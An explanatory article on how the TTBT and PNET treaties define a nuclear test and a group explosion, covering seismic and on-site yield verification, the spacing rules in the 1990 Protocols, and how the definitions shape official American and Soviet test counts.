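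The government that fires the charges must also choose their positions, order and timing so that no explosion interferes with the hydrodynamic measurement of another. If the engineering project makes this impossible, the two sides may agree on other methods for a group of up to 150 kilotons. The Protocol makes no such exception for larger groups, which are lawful only if the other side can measure every explosion in them.

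The local seismic network becomes available at 150 kilotons instead of 500, and it may have up to eight more stations than there are charges. Its stated purpose is to count the individual explosions in the group. For the group of eleven 130-kiloton charges, specialists could install up to 19 stations, all within 15 kilometres of points directly above the charges. If the seismometers recorded twelve explosions, the other government would have evidence of an undeclared one, even if every hydrodynamic measurement matched the declared yield.

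The 1990 rules also subject small groups to more checks. Time's *Saving the Caspian* describes a 1971 Soviet test on the canal route in which three 15-kiloton charges, about 150 metres apart, exploded simultaneously. The 1976 Protocol would have required the Soviet Union only to provide data on this 45-kiloton group, while the 1990 rules would have also allowed the other side to inspect the site.

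Unlike the routine notices for weapon tests, the notices for a group of explosions are precise enough to show whether the group meets the definition. If the other side decides to inspect or measure, it learns the planned intervals between explosions to within 0.1 second and the relative position of each charge to within 100 metres. These margins are small compared with five seconds and 40 kilometres. A government that planned a gap of 5.1 seconds in the middle of the eleven charges would have to disclose it at least 60 days before workers began placing them.

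The 1990 Protocol dropped the clause on five small explosions, but it limits group explosions in an emergency, when a government cannot give the usual 180 days' notice before it begins to place the charges. The planned total yield may then not exceed 100 kilotons, and the group may not include more than three explosions of any size unless the two governments agree otherwise. Neither government has used these procedures for an explosion, because both had ended their peaceful-explosion programmes before the treaty entered into force.

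## What instruments can tell apart, and how the limits relate to it

In a 1976 briefing to allied governments, the U.S. Department of State described a group explosion as explosions so close in distance and time that distant seismometers ("teleseismic means") "cannot reliably distinguish and measure the yields" of each one. Even when seismologists can tell that two devices exploded, they may not know how large each one was, and without those sizes nobody can check the PNET's limit of 150 kilotons on each explosion.

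This is also why the treaty's rules change at 150 kilotons. If a group's total is 150 kilotons or less, no single explosion can be larger than that, so an estimate of the total is enough. If the total is higher, one explosion could exceed the limit, so someone has to measure each explosion from nearby.

The briefing, the treaty and its two Protocols give no reason for choosing five seconds or 40 kilometres. The TTBT's 1990 Protocol also gives none for its limits of 0.1 second and two kilometres. Seismology can show whether the four numbers suit the stated purpose, but not whether the negotiators chose them for that reason.

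### From a wave to a yield

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, sets out the usual method. Seismologists rely mainly on P waves, compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior and reach a station first. At stations more than 2,000 kilometres away, one cycle of the wave typically lasts 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The seismologist measures the largest cycle in the first few seconds, from peak to trough, and calculates a magnitude:

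mb = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the height of the wave in nanometres of ground movement, T is the length of the cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so doubling the wave's height adds 0.30 to the magnitude.

A second formula converts the magnitude into a yield. *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions by network averaged teleseismic* (2009) quotes one that Barker and colleagues used for the Shagan site, part of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in East Kazakhstan:

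mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, so a 150-kiloton explosion at Shagan has a magnitude of about 6.08. Both constants vary from place to place. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives formulas by Adushkin for two test sites, and the paper on the Indian explosions gives another for granite in Nevada and at Hoggar in the Sahara.

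| Place | Formula | Magnitude of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Shagan | 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 6.08 |
| East Kazakhstan (Adushkin) | 4.45 + 0.77 log Y | 6.13 |
| Nevada Test Site (Adushkin) | 3.87 + 0.86 log Y | 5.74 |
| Granite at Hoggar and in Nevada | 3.93 + 0.89 log Y | 5.87 |

Adushkin's formulas give a 150-kiloton explosion a magnitude almost 0.4 higher in East Kazakhstan than in Nevada. One cause is the hot rock deep under Nevada, which weakens P waves. Explosions at the two sites also transfer their energy to the ground differently. A seismologist who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh explosion would calculate a yield of about 420 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

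American seismologists therefore subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, and in the 1980s its size was central to the argument over Soviet compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that Sykes and colleagues, using a correction of 0.35, found that the six largest East Kazakh explosions from 1976 to 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons, as expected if the Soviet government was testing up to the limit. With the Shagan formula, reducing the correction by 0.1 raises every yield estimate by about 36 percent.

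A similar dispute followed India's three explosions of 11 May 1998. Barker and colleagues used the Shagan formula to calculate a yield of only 12 kilotons. The 2009 paper argues that this formula does not suit India's test site and that the signals fit a much larger yield.

Even with the right constants, a seismologist can only estimate an explosion's yield within a range. The Office of Technology Assessment put the uncertainty for large Soviet explosions at a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, and expected a factor of 1.3 once seismologists had calibrated the site with explosions of known yield. With a factor of 1.3, about 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 115 and 195 kilotons.

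### Two explosions that look like one

Suppose two 150-kiloton devices explode at the same moment, close together. Their waves arrive together and add up to a wave twice as high, so the magnitude rises by 0.30, from 6.08 to 6.38. At Shagan, a single explosion would need about 380 kilotons to reach that magnitude:

Y = 150 × 2^(1/0.75) ≈ 378 kilotons

The two devices released only 300 kilotons. The estimate is too high because wave height grows more slowly than yield. Doubling the yield of one device makes the wave 1.68 times as high, while firing a second identical device makes it twice as high. The other three formulas in the table give between 330 and 370 kilotons for the same pair.

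A distant station therefore records a group's combined wave, which is only a rough guide to the group's aggregate yield. By the Shagan formula, the three 60-kiloton devices, which total 180 kilotons, would look like a single explosion of about 260 kilotons. Two 70-kiloton devices would look like a single explosion of about 176 kilotons, even though their total of 140 is lawful, so a government might need on-site measurements to prove that it had kept to the limit.

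A small extra device is much harder to notice. If a government fired a 10-kiloton device together with a 150-kiloton one, the test would exceed the cap by 10 kilotons and would look like a single explosion of about 177 kilotons. A lawful 150-kiloton explosion could easily produce the same estimate. All these figures assume that the devices do not disturb each other and that their waves have the same shape.

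If the second device explodes slightly later, the two waves are out of step and add up to less. For two equal waves with a frequency of f cycles a second that arrive τ seconds apart, the height of the sum is |cos(πfτ)| times its height when they arrive together. The table applies this formula to waves of one cycle a second from two 150-kiloton explosions at Shagan.

| Gap between arrivals | Share of the simultaneous sum | The pair looks like |
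|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 380 kilotons |
| 0.1 second | 95% | 350 kilotons |
| 0.2 second | 81% | 285 kilotons |
| 0.3 second | 59% | 185 kilotons |
| 0.5 second | 0% | No usable estimate |

At a gap of 0.1 second, the magnitude is only 0.02 lower than for simultaneous arrivals. Single-station magnitudes typically vary by 0.1 to 0.15 even after corrections, so this difference would be too small to distinguish from the scatter. The result depends somewhat on how long a wave cycle lasts. At the same gap, the combined amplitude is 81 percent of its simultaneous value for a 0.5-second cycle and 98 percent for a 1.5-second cycle.

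Two signals half a second apart cancel completely only if they are continuous waves. A real P wave is a short pulse, so part of the first signal arrives before the second can cancel it. Waves of other frequencies do not cancel at that gap.

### Arrival times at a distant station

Distance between two explosions also separates their signals, because one wave has further to travel. At stations roughly 3,000 to 10,000 kilometres away, a P wave arrives about 0.04 to 0.08 second later for each kilometre farther from the station that it starts. The delay is short because the wave sets out steeply downwards, so moving its starting point along the surface changes its path length only slightly.

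Comparing these delays with the treaty limits relies on inference from ordinary seismology, not on an official account of where the limits came from.

| | Weapon-test rule | PNET |
|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | 2 km | 40 km |
| Greatest shift in arrival time from that distance | 0.08 to 0.16 second | 1.6 to 3.2 seconds |
| Time limit | 0.1 second | 5 seconds |
| Possible gaps between arrivals for two explosions at both limits | 0 to 0.26 second | 1.8 to 8.2 seconds |

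A distance of two kilometres shifts a seismic signal's arrival by about 0.1 second, which is also the time limit for weapon tests. Forty kilometres shifts it by about two to three seconds, roughly half the PNET's time limit. Each rule's time and distance limits therefore have effects of similar size. We would expect this if the negotiators had chosen them together with seismic signals in mind, but the numbers are so round that it could also be a coincidence.

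The shift is greatest at a station in line with the two explosions and close to zero at a station at right angles to that line. Two simultaneous explosions 41 kilometres apart do not form a group under the PNET, yet some stations would receive their waves together. A seismologist would need data from stations in other directions to tell the explosions apart. By contrast, a delay between two explosions at the same place appears at every station.

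### How short a gap seismologists can detect

Seismologists can also look for a second explosion in the spectrum of a signal, which shows its strength at each frequency. When two similar waves overlap, they reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. If S(f) is the power of the first signal at frequency f, and the second wave is a times as high and arrives τ seconds later, the combined power is:

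P(f) = S(f) × (1 + a² + 2a cos 2πfτ)

The spectrum therefore has dips at regular intervals. The first is at a frequency of 1/(2τ), which is five cycles a second for a gap τ of 0.1 second.

Baumgardt and Ziegler (1987), in *Spectral Evidence for Source Multiplicity in Explosions*, looked for such dips in recordings from NORSAR, a large array of seismometers in Norway. NORSAR's filters removed frequencies above five cycles a second, so the first dip from a 0.1-second gap would fall at the edge of the recorded frequency range. They concluded that NORSAR could resolve only gaps of about 0.2 to 0.3 second or longer.

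Baumgardt and Ziegler then examined six presumed Soviet peaceful nuclear explosions, between about 1,100 and 2,800 kilometres away. All six spectra had dips, and for four of them they estimated gaps of 0.75 to 1.4 seconds between explosions. A wave that reflects off the ground above a single explosion can also cause dips, so they checked whether the same pattern appeared in the kinds of wave that arrive later. It partly did, although noise obscured much of it. They could not firmly establish the number of explosions or their order.

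These results support the weapon-test limits only in part. Signals from two explosions within 0.1 second and two kilometres of each other reach a distant station at most 0.26 second apart. NORSAR could seldom have separated them, so it makes sense to count them as one test. But two explosions 0.15 second apart at the same place would also have looked like one, yet the definition counts them as two tests. The time limit would have needed to be at least 0.2 second to combine every pair that NORSAR could not separate. The Protocol covers part of this range with an additional requirement for tests less than two seconds apart.

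A nearer station can separate explosions that are closer together in time. NORESS, a smaller array in Norway, recorded higher frequencies, and Baumgardt and Ziegler used it to find a gap of about 0.08 second between two blasts at a dam construction site 300 to 400 kilometres away. Seismic stations inside the testing country might therefore separate some explosions that belong to one test. This would be harder if one device were much smaller than the other, because the dips would be shallow. By the Shagan formula, if a 10-kiloton device exploded just after a 150-kiloton one, the power at the dips would still be about three-fifths of the power at the peaks.

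The PNET's five-second limit is much longer than the gaps that Baumgardt and Ziegler detected. A limit that long makes more sense if the purpose is to measure each explosion's yield, not just count the explosions. Seismologists take the magnitude from the first few seconds of the P wave, so a second explosion during that time can change the magnitude estimate for the first.

Seismologists also estimate yields from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and have cycles of about 20 seconds. If two equal Rayleigh waves arrive five seconds apart, their combined amplitude is still 71 percent of what it would be if they arrived together, so they are very hard to measure separately. Even with a five-second gap, some pairs of explosions cannot be measured separately from a distance, because the end of a large explosion's signal can hide a much smaller explosion that follows it.

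### Keeping explosions apart for on-site measurement

The two definitions limit how far apart explosions can be and still count together. On-site measurement instead requires a minimum spacing, so that specialists can measure each explosion separately.

In CORRTEX, the American version of hydrodynamic measurement, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the sensing cable, and equipment on the surface repeatedly measures how much of the cable is still intact. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the useful part of the record for a 150-kiloton explosion runs from about 0.5 to about 2.6 milliseconds after detonation, as the shock wave expands from 11 to 24 metres from the device.

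A one-metre error in the distance changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. If another device's shock wave reaches the cable first, the measurement may capture the wrong explosion or only part of the combined yield.

The 1990 Protocol in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* therefore sets two conditions for a weapon test with several explosions if the verifying side intends to make hydrodynamic measurements. The nearest points of adjacent canisters must be at least 50 metres apart. The testing side must also time the explosions so that specialists can measure each one over at least 30 metres of the nearest sensor hole. The conditions do not apply if the two governments agree on other verification measures for the test.

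At the minimum spacing, the second condition is much stricter than the 0.1 second in the definition of a test. If two canisters are in separate holes 50 metres apart, the sensor hole for the second device may be only about 40 metres from the first device. In hard rock, a compression wave from the first explosion travels at about six kilometres a second and would cover that distance in less than seven milliseconds. If the second device fired 10 milliseconds after the first, the shock wave could already have damaged the second device's cable. To use the full 0.1 second in such rock, the testing side would have to put the first device roughly 600 metres from that cable.

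### The spacing formulas of 1976

The spacing and timing formulas in the PNET's 1976 Protocol, which never took effect, dealt with the same problem for groups above 150 kilotons. In *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America and the*, D is the distance in metres between one explosive and any part of the measuring equipment for another. It is therefore not quite the distance between the two explosives. If W is the planned yield in kilotons of the larger explosive, and t is the time between the two explosions in milliseconds, the rules for explosives in separate holes are:

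D ≥ 10 × W^(1/3)

t ≤ (D − 10 × W^(1/3)) ÷ 6

For a pair whose larger explosive has a yield of 100 kilotons, the minimum distance is 10 times the cube root of 100, or about 46 metres. If D is 500 metres, it exceeds the minimum by about 454 metres. One-sixth of 454 is about 76, so the two explosions may be at most 76 milliseconds apart.

The Protocol does not explain the number six, but six metres per millisecond is six kilometres a second, about the speed of a compression wave in hard rock. The formula probably requires the second device to explode before the disturbance from the first gets too close to the second device's equipment. The 46 metres at the end would then leave room for measuring the second explosion. For 100 kilotons, the useful record extends to only about 21 metres from the device.

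| Distance D, for a larger explosive of 100 kilotons | Longest permitted delay |
|---|---|
| 46 metres | Practically none |
| 100 metres | 9 milliseconds |
| 500 metres | 76 milliseconds |
| 2 kilometres | 326 milliseconds |
| 30 kilometres | 5 seconds |

For a large group, this formula would often have set a much shorter time limit than the treaty's definition. Neighbouring charges in a canal row, a few hundred metres apart, would have had to explode within tens of milliseconds of each other. Charges would have had to be at least about 30 kilometres apart to use the full five seconds. A line of eleven charges, each 40 kilometres and 4.9 seconds from the next, would have satisfied the formula, which allows about 6.7 seconds at that distance.

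Explosives in the same hole had a minimum delay instead of a maximum. The distance between them in metres had to be at least 10 times the cube root of the larger yield in kilotons, and the one farthest from the entrance had to explode first. The delay in milliseconds had to be at least the cube root of the largest yield in the hole. For 100-kiloton explosives, that means a distance of at least 46 metres and a delay of at least 4.6 milliseconds.

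The layout of the cables probably explains this order. The cable for the deepest explosive runs up towards the entrance, past the explosives above it. If one of those exploded first, it would cut the cable before anyone had measured the deepest explosion. The useful record for 100 kilotons is complete after about 2.3 milliseconds, so a delay of 4.6 milliseconds leaves a margin. By then the shock wave has travelled roughly 30 metres and has not yet reached the next explosive.

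For large explosions, on-site measurement is no more accurate than distant measurement at a well-calibrated test site. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for both, though the factor claimed for on-site measurement applies only above 50 kilotons. On-site measurement works less well for small explosions because specialists must measure the shock wave much closer to the device. For one kiloton, the useful record ends only about 4.5 metres from the device.

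This weakness may be another reason why the 1976 Protocol allowed no more than five explosions of 50 kilotons or less in a group with a total yield above 500 kilotons. For a group of a hundred 15-kiloton charges, observers would have had to measure yields below the range for which American officials claimed that accuracy.

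## What deliberate spacing gains, and the further rules that limit it

The weapon-test rule adds up the yields of simultaneous explosions, so a government gains nothing by dividing 300 kilotons between two devices, or by claiming to have done so. But because it chooses the firing times, it can wait slightly longer between explosions than the definition's limit.

Two 150-kiloton devices that explode 0.05 second apart in neighbouring holes count as one test with twice the permitted yield, which is a serious violation. If they explode 0.2 second apart, they count as two tests, both permitted because each is exactly at the cap.

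### Two seconds and 15 minutes

A separate rule limits what a government can do with that extra 0.15 second. Under Section III, paragraph 5 of the 1990 Protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), a government may carry out two tests less than two seconds apart, each with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, only if both governments agree on verification measures. The devices 0.2 second apart are still two tests, each with its own 150-kiloton limit, but the other government can block them by withholding its agreement.

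The two-second rule applies at any distance, whether the tests are in adjacent holes, at opposite ends of the Nevada Test Site, or at Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya. If two 150-kiloton devices explode simultaneously three kilometres apart, they count as two tests because they do not fit into the two-kilometre circle, but they still need the other side's agreement. To get outside both rules, a government has to move the devices apart and also wait two seconds between explosions.

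If the government waits 2.1 seconds between the two explosions, neither the definition nor the two-second rule prevents it from firing both devices without special agreement, or from firing a third after another 2.1 seconds. The rule covers only gaps of less than two seconds, so a government could in theory carry out 31 tests of 150 kilotons in one minute, spaced two seconds apart, with a total yield of 4,650 kilotons. It would have to announce every test well in advance, and the other side could measure each yield at the site.

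| Two 150-kiloton devices at a test site | How they count | Do the cap and spacing rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres and 0.05 second apart | One test of 300 kilotons | No |
| 500 metres and 0.2 second apart | Two tests of 150 kilotons | Only with agreed verification measures |
| Three kilometres apart, simultaneous | Two tests of 150 kilotons | Only with agreed verification measures |
| Any distance, 2.1 seconds apart | Two tests of 150 kilotons | Yes |
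| Any distance, 2.1 seconds apart, one a reference test | Two tests of 150 kilotons | Only if both governments waive the 15-minute gap |

The two-second rule applies only if both tests have planned yields above 35 kilotons. A 60-kiloton test and a 30-kiloton test may take place 0.2 second apart without any agreement. The planned yield is the total for each test, so the rule covers three 15-kiloton devices that count as one 45-kiloton test.

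Two seconds is also too short to guarantee clean seismic measurements, since signals from explosions 2.1 seconds apart can still overlap at distant stations. Measurement at the site is more reliable, but the rules that protect it do not mention two neighbouring tests. They keep canisters 50 metres apart and time the explosions to allow separate measurements when there are several explosions within one test.

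The other government could still object to an interval that seemed designed to spoil its measurements. Article II of the treaty forbids each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification", which include its distant seismic stations. It also requires the two governments to consult and answer inquiries when necessary. But the treaty does not specify whether firing two lawful tests close together could count as interference, and the government that fired them would point out that it obeyed the Protocol's explicit rule on spacing.

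The Protocol requires a much longer gap around a reference test. If the verifying side intends to make hydrodynamic measurements of a test above 50 kilotons with an unusual layout, it can also require a reference test with a standard layout. It estimates the yields of both tests remotely and measures the yield of the reference test on site. It can then use the error in its remote estimate of the reference test to check its estimate for the unusual test.

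For example, distant stations might give 100 kilotons for the reference test and 120 for the unusual one. If sensors at the site show that the reference test released 110 kilotons, the distant estimate was about nine percent too low. With the same correction, the estimate for the unusual test rises to 132 kilotons.

An error in the seismic estimate of the reference test would carry over to the other result. No test may therefore take place within 15 minutes before or after a reference test unless the governments agree otherwise. This rule applies at any yield and any distance, so it rules out even a one-kiloton test at another site in the same country. The 15-minute gap is 450 times as long as the two seconds that normally separate large tests.

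### Six seconds between peaceful explosions

The PNET caps the total yield of a group, so spacing can gain more there. If a government fires eleven 150-kiloton charges 4.9 seconds apart, along a line with 40 kilometres between neighbours, they form a group of 1,650 kilotons, which is over the 1,500-kiloton cap.

If the government fires the same charges six seconds apart, they count as eleven individual explosions, each exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, and the group ceiling no longer applies. The series takes 60 seconds instead of 49.

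The PNET has no counterpart to the two-second rule. The treaty and its 1990 Protocol regulate the time between explosions only within a group, and they set no minimum gap between groups or between individual explosions.

Splitting the series also frees the government from several other duties. A group above 150 kilotons needs specially agreed verification procedures. Either government can call a meeting of their Joint Consultative Commission, which must convene within 30 days of the notice, and the group explosion cannot take place until at least 150 days after the governments reach agreement. None of this applies to eleven individual explosions. The other side also loses its right to a local seismic network, and the government no longer has to ensure that charges in a group don't disrupt each other's measurement.

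The other side would still know about the plan. Each charge exceeds 50 kilotons, so foreign specialists may measure it at the site, and the government must give notice at least 180 days before workers begin to place it. At least two days before each explosion, the government must also state the planned detonation time to within 0.1 second, so the other side would see eleven planned times six seconds apart.

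The other government could raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Commission, which may discuss "situations which may be considered ambiguous". But a six-second interval is clearly longer than five seconds, and the definitions in the two treaties do not depend on why a government chose an interval, unlike laws that forbid splitting a cash deposit to avoid a reporting threshold. The Commission may consider amendments to the treaty, but both governments would have to consent to a longer minimum gap.

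The objecting side would have a stronger case if one explosion ruined the on-site measurement of the next. Article IV obliges each government not to interfere with the verification measures in the Protocol, whether or not the explosions form a group. This duty could force the testing government to move the charges or wait longer, but it would not make the 1,500-kiloton ceiling apply again.

### Soviet explosions five minutes apart

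Soviet engineers fired some peaceful explosions in quick succession. The *PNE 117 list* (2001) from IRIS, a consortium of American universities that collects seismic data, includes a series called Vega 3, in which four charges exploded at five-minute intervals on 16 October 1982, all within about four kilometres of each other. Three had yields of 8.5 kilotons and the fourth 13.5, for a total of 39 kilotons. In the Lira 1 series on 10 July 1983, three 15-kiloton charges exploded five minutes apart, within about three kilometres of each other.

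If the engineers had fired either series with gaps of five seconds or less, it would have counted as a group of more than 35 kilotons, and the 1990 rules would have allowed foreign inspectors to examine the site. Treated as individual explosions, none of these charges would have given the other side a regular right to inspect. The two governments agreed on those rules only years later, so the engineers cannot have chosen the interval to avoid them. But the two series show that some engineering projects don't need simultaneous explosions, so a government could avoid group status with almost no loss to the project.

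A five-minute gap also helps verification. The IRIS list gives a separate seismic magnitude for each explosion in both series. Gaps of only a few seconds are more troublesome because they are long enough to avoid a counting rule but too short for clean separate measurements.

Engineers digging a canal with nuclear charges have less freedom to space the explosions, because neighbouring charges in a row have to go off almost together. A six-second pause within a row would interfere with the digging, but engineers could still pause between rows. The proposed Soviet canal would have needed at least 24 groups of charges. If the charges in each group exploded almost at once, with six seconds between groups, all 24 groups could lawfully go off in a little over two minutes, provided that the other government had agreed on verification procedures for each group. The ceiling therefore limits only how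 much a government can excavate at one time.

### Whether spacing defeats the cap

The 150-kiloton cap was never a limit on the total energy of a testing programme. A government could always fire one 150-kiloton device on Monday and another on Tuesday. Firing them 2.1 seconds apart releases the same 300 kilotons and only makes seismic measurement more difficult, so allowing it does not make the cap pointless.

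The cap limits the yield at which a government can test any single device. Two 150-kiloton explosions may show twice that a 150-kiloton design works, but they do not show that a 300-kiloton warhead would. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise describes the treaty as restricting the explosive force of the warheads and bombs that the two countries could test.

American officials gave the same purpose in 1990. C. Paul Robinson, who negotiated the new Protocols for the United States, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the aim was to prevent, or at least restrain, the development of very high-yield weapons. In the Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record (1990), Senator Paul Sarbanes argued that the cap would stop the development of warheads meant mainly for large cities or targets built to withstand a first strike. Senator Dale Bumpers said the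 treaties had already kept American scientists from working on new high-yield designs, because both countries had observed the limit before ratification.

This is a good answer to the claim that spacing makes the cap useless, but how much the cap held back weapons work as a whole is less clear. Senator Edward Kennedy, who voted for the treaties but thought they achieved little, told the Senate that the negotiators had chosen 150 kilotons for its "minimal impact on nuclear weapons development programs". He quoted 1987 testimony by Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two main American weapon-design laboratories. Batzel had said that, judging by American experience, raising test yields from 150 to 300 kilotons would not have brought very significant design advantages.

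If, as Batzel testified, a 300-kiloton test offers little more than a 150-kiloton one, a government has little reason to exceed the cap, but the cap also prevents little at that level. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that tests under 150 kilotons could meet most testing needs, but that a government might want larger tests to confirm the performance, reliability or safety of a weapon at its full yield. Spacing cannot meet that need, because each explosion still has to stay under the cap.

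The cap did even less to limit the number of tests. Article I requires each government only to keep its tests to "a minimum" and gives no figure. According to Kennedy, the United States carried out about 126 tests and the Soviet Union about 140 during the eight years American officials pressed for on-site measurement. Together that is about 33 a year.

The TTBT does not limit the number of tests, so a government loses almost nothing when two explosions count as two tests. In May 1989 members of both houses of Congress wrote to President Bush to propose an agreed quota, with both the number of tests and their permitted size falling until testing stopped. Under such a treaty, a government that fired two 150-kiloton devices 2.1 seconds apart would use up two tests from its quota. If it fired them within 0.1 second to use only one, their combined yield would exceed the limit.

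A lower cap would need different spacing rules. In views attached to the committee's report, Senator John Glenn suggested a first limit of about 15 kilotons, with later reductions to one kiloton. The two-second rule covers only tests above 35 kilotons, so it would never apply to a lawful test under Glenn's limit. Unless negotiators also lowered the 35-kiloton threshold, a government could fire any number of 15-kiloton devices 0.2 second apart without the other side's agreement.

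For peaceful explosions, the argument about single devices supports the 150-kiloton limit on each explosion but not the 1,500-kiloton limit on a group. No charge in the series of eleven exceeds 150 kilotons, so the government learns nothing about a larger weapon whether the interval is 4.9 seconds or six. If the group limit was meant to restrict the size of engineering projects, it fails, because a government can space the charges further apart.

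If the purpose was verification, spacing undermines it less, because the other side can still measure each large charge at the site. But the other side loses the local seismic network, which was there to reveal undeclared explosions. A series of eleven large individual explosions would therefore give the other side less protection than a group of ten, even though the total yield is higher.

Soviet projects never came near the limit. *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts 122 explosions that used 128 explosives between 1965 and 1988. Most had yields of two to 20 kilotons, and the largest was 140 kilotons. Group explosions were rare, since at most six of the 122 can have involved more than one explosive.

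### What the Senate concluded in 1990

Before the Senate voted on the treaties, its Select Committee on Intelligence spent more than two years studying whether the United States could detect Soviet violations. The committee's unclassified findings list "limits on closely-spaced nuclear tests" among the provisions that negotiators designed specifically to prevent evasion. The findings also list the local seismic network for large groups of peaceful explosions and the requirement that the other government agree before such a group could go ahead.

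The committee concluded that American monitoring and the new Protocols were together sufficient to check compliance with the 150-kiloton limits. The Soviet Union might test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it, but exceeding the limit significantly would require a long, expensive and risky effort at concealment. American experts could not think of a reason for the smaller violations, and no executive branch witness expected the Soviet Union to attempt any evasion.

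The committee considered schemes involving several explosions and judged them more feasible for getting around the 35- and 50-kiloton levels than for any large violation of the 150-kiloton limit. That fits the two-second rule, which covers pairs of tests above 35 kilotons but not smaller ones, so its protection is strongest for the explosions that matter most to that limit.

Boren (1990), the committee's chairman, told the Senate in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* that the government could monitor the limits effectively. The committee had approved a 116-page classified report two days earlier, so the public findings include the conclusions but omit most of the evidence.

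Kennedy thought that monitoring had been good enough long before 1990. In the 1970s, American yield estimates had an uncertainty factor of two. A Soviet test of 300 kilotons then had only one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, by his figures. For two such tests, he multiplied the chances:

1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

A 300-kiloton test had one chance in 40 of passing as lawful, and three such tests had one chance in 64,000 of all passing. On-site measurement, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, lowered the yield that had one chance in 40 of passing to 195 kilotons. Better seismic methods had already reduced the chance that a 190-kiloton test would appear to be within the cap from 25 percent to about ten percent, and on-site measurement reduced it to about five. Kennedy saw no strategic value in the improvement.

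Kennedy's figures for two or three tests are probably too optimistic. Multiplying the chances is correct only if the errors are independent, but seismologists used the same correction for the rock under a test site every time. An error in that correction would have made all their estimates for the site too high or all of them too low. Tests a few seconds apart share another source of error, because their signals can overlap. On-site measurement avoids both problems, so it was more useful against closely spaced tests than Kennedy's calculation for single explosions suggests.

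A joint commission of the two governments can change certain provisions of the weapon-test Protocol. The committee also wanted changes to essential verification provisions to require the Senate's consent, but the administration promised only to notify the Senate before any change became binding.

That did not delay approval. On 25 September 1990 the Senate held one roll call that counted as a separate vote on each treaty. Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* records the result for the PNET as 98 to 0.

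## How the definition changes the count of nuclear tests

In 1990, negotiators defined a test so that two governments could apply a treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Officials, seismologists and arms-control groups now use the same definition to count a country's nuclear tests. They apply it to explosions from decades before 1990 and to countries that never joined the treaty.

### The American list

*United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (DOE/NV-209, Revision 16, 2015), the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, gives 1,054 tests and 1,149 detonations. There are more detonations than tests because 63 of the tests, 62 in Nevada and one in Colorado, had more than one detonation. The list leaves out the two bombs dropped on Japan.

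The department prints the TTBT definition above these figures but has not used it to reclassify explosions already listed as tests. On 23 September 1982 the United States fired two devices, Huron Landing and Diamond Ace, simultaneously and announced them as two tests. The department acknowledges that they would be one test under the 1990 definition. Merging them would lower the total to 1,053 tests and leave the 1,149 detonations unchanged. The department mentions this pair only as an example, so there may be others. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives 1,054 as the American total "by its own count".

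Some tests on the list fall outside the definition, which covers only underground explosions at a test site named in the Protocol. Of the 1,054 tests, 215 took place in the atmosphere or under water, and the list counts each of those explosions as a test. Colorado has no test site named in the Protocol, but the department still counts the three devices fired there as one test.

Readers also cannot always check the 0.1-second condition. American firing systems could delay an explosion by up to 0.15 second. The list gives times to the nearest 0.01 second where officials know the delay, and zeros otherwise.

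Sources also disagree about how many of the tests the United States conducted alone. The department attributes 1,026 tests to the United States alone and 28 to joint work with the United Kingdom. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which relies on the 1994 revision, gives 1,030 and 24. The difference probably comes from four joint experiments on storage and transport accidents, which had no nuclear yield and which the department now classes as joint tests.

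### The Russian catalogue

In 1996 two Russian ministries published a catalogue of Soviet nuclear explosions. *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a working paper by the American environmental group NRDC, gives the catalogue's totals as 715 tests and 969 devices. The catalogue uses the TTBT definition for underground tests. Russian officials applied it retroactively to the whole programme, because Soviet testing had ended before the definition entered into force.

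The Russian rule also excludes experiments that released the energy of about one ton of TNT or less, unless the device failed or the purpose was safety. The American list includes underground detonations with little or no yield. One entry, a 1955 safety experiment with a yield of 36 grams, would also count under the Russian rule because of its purpose. The two approaches therefore differ only on very small experiments that were neither failures nor safety experiments.

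According to NRDC, 145 Soviet tests, or 20 percent, used more than one device, compared with six percent of American tests. The paper lists 254 devices for those 145 tests, but that is the total number of Soviet devices (969) minus the total number of Soviet tests (715). The other 570 tests used one device each, so the 145 tests used 399. The paper's breakdown by number of devices per test also adds up to 399 if there were 33 three-device tests, not "three" as printed.

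| | United States, including joint tests | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,054 | 715 |
| Tests with more than one device | 63 | 145 |
| Devices in those tests | 158 | 399 |
| All devices | 1,149 | 969 |
| Devices per 100 tests | 109 | 136 |

The catalogue's table of tests by purpose, reproduced on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, lists 559 military tests with 796 devices and 156 peaceful tests with 173 devices. The peaceful total includes 32 tests, with 38 devices, that developed explosives for engineering projects. Those 32 would count as weapon tests under the two treaties.

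That leaves 124 explosions for actual projects, which used 135 devices. Nordyke counted 122 such explosions with 128 devices, and IRIS lists 117.

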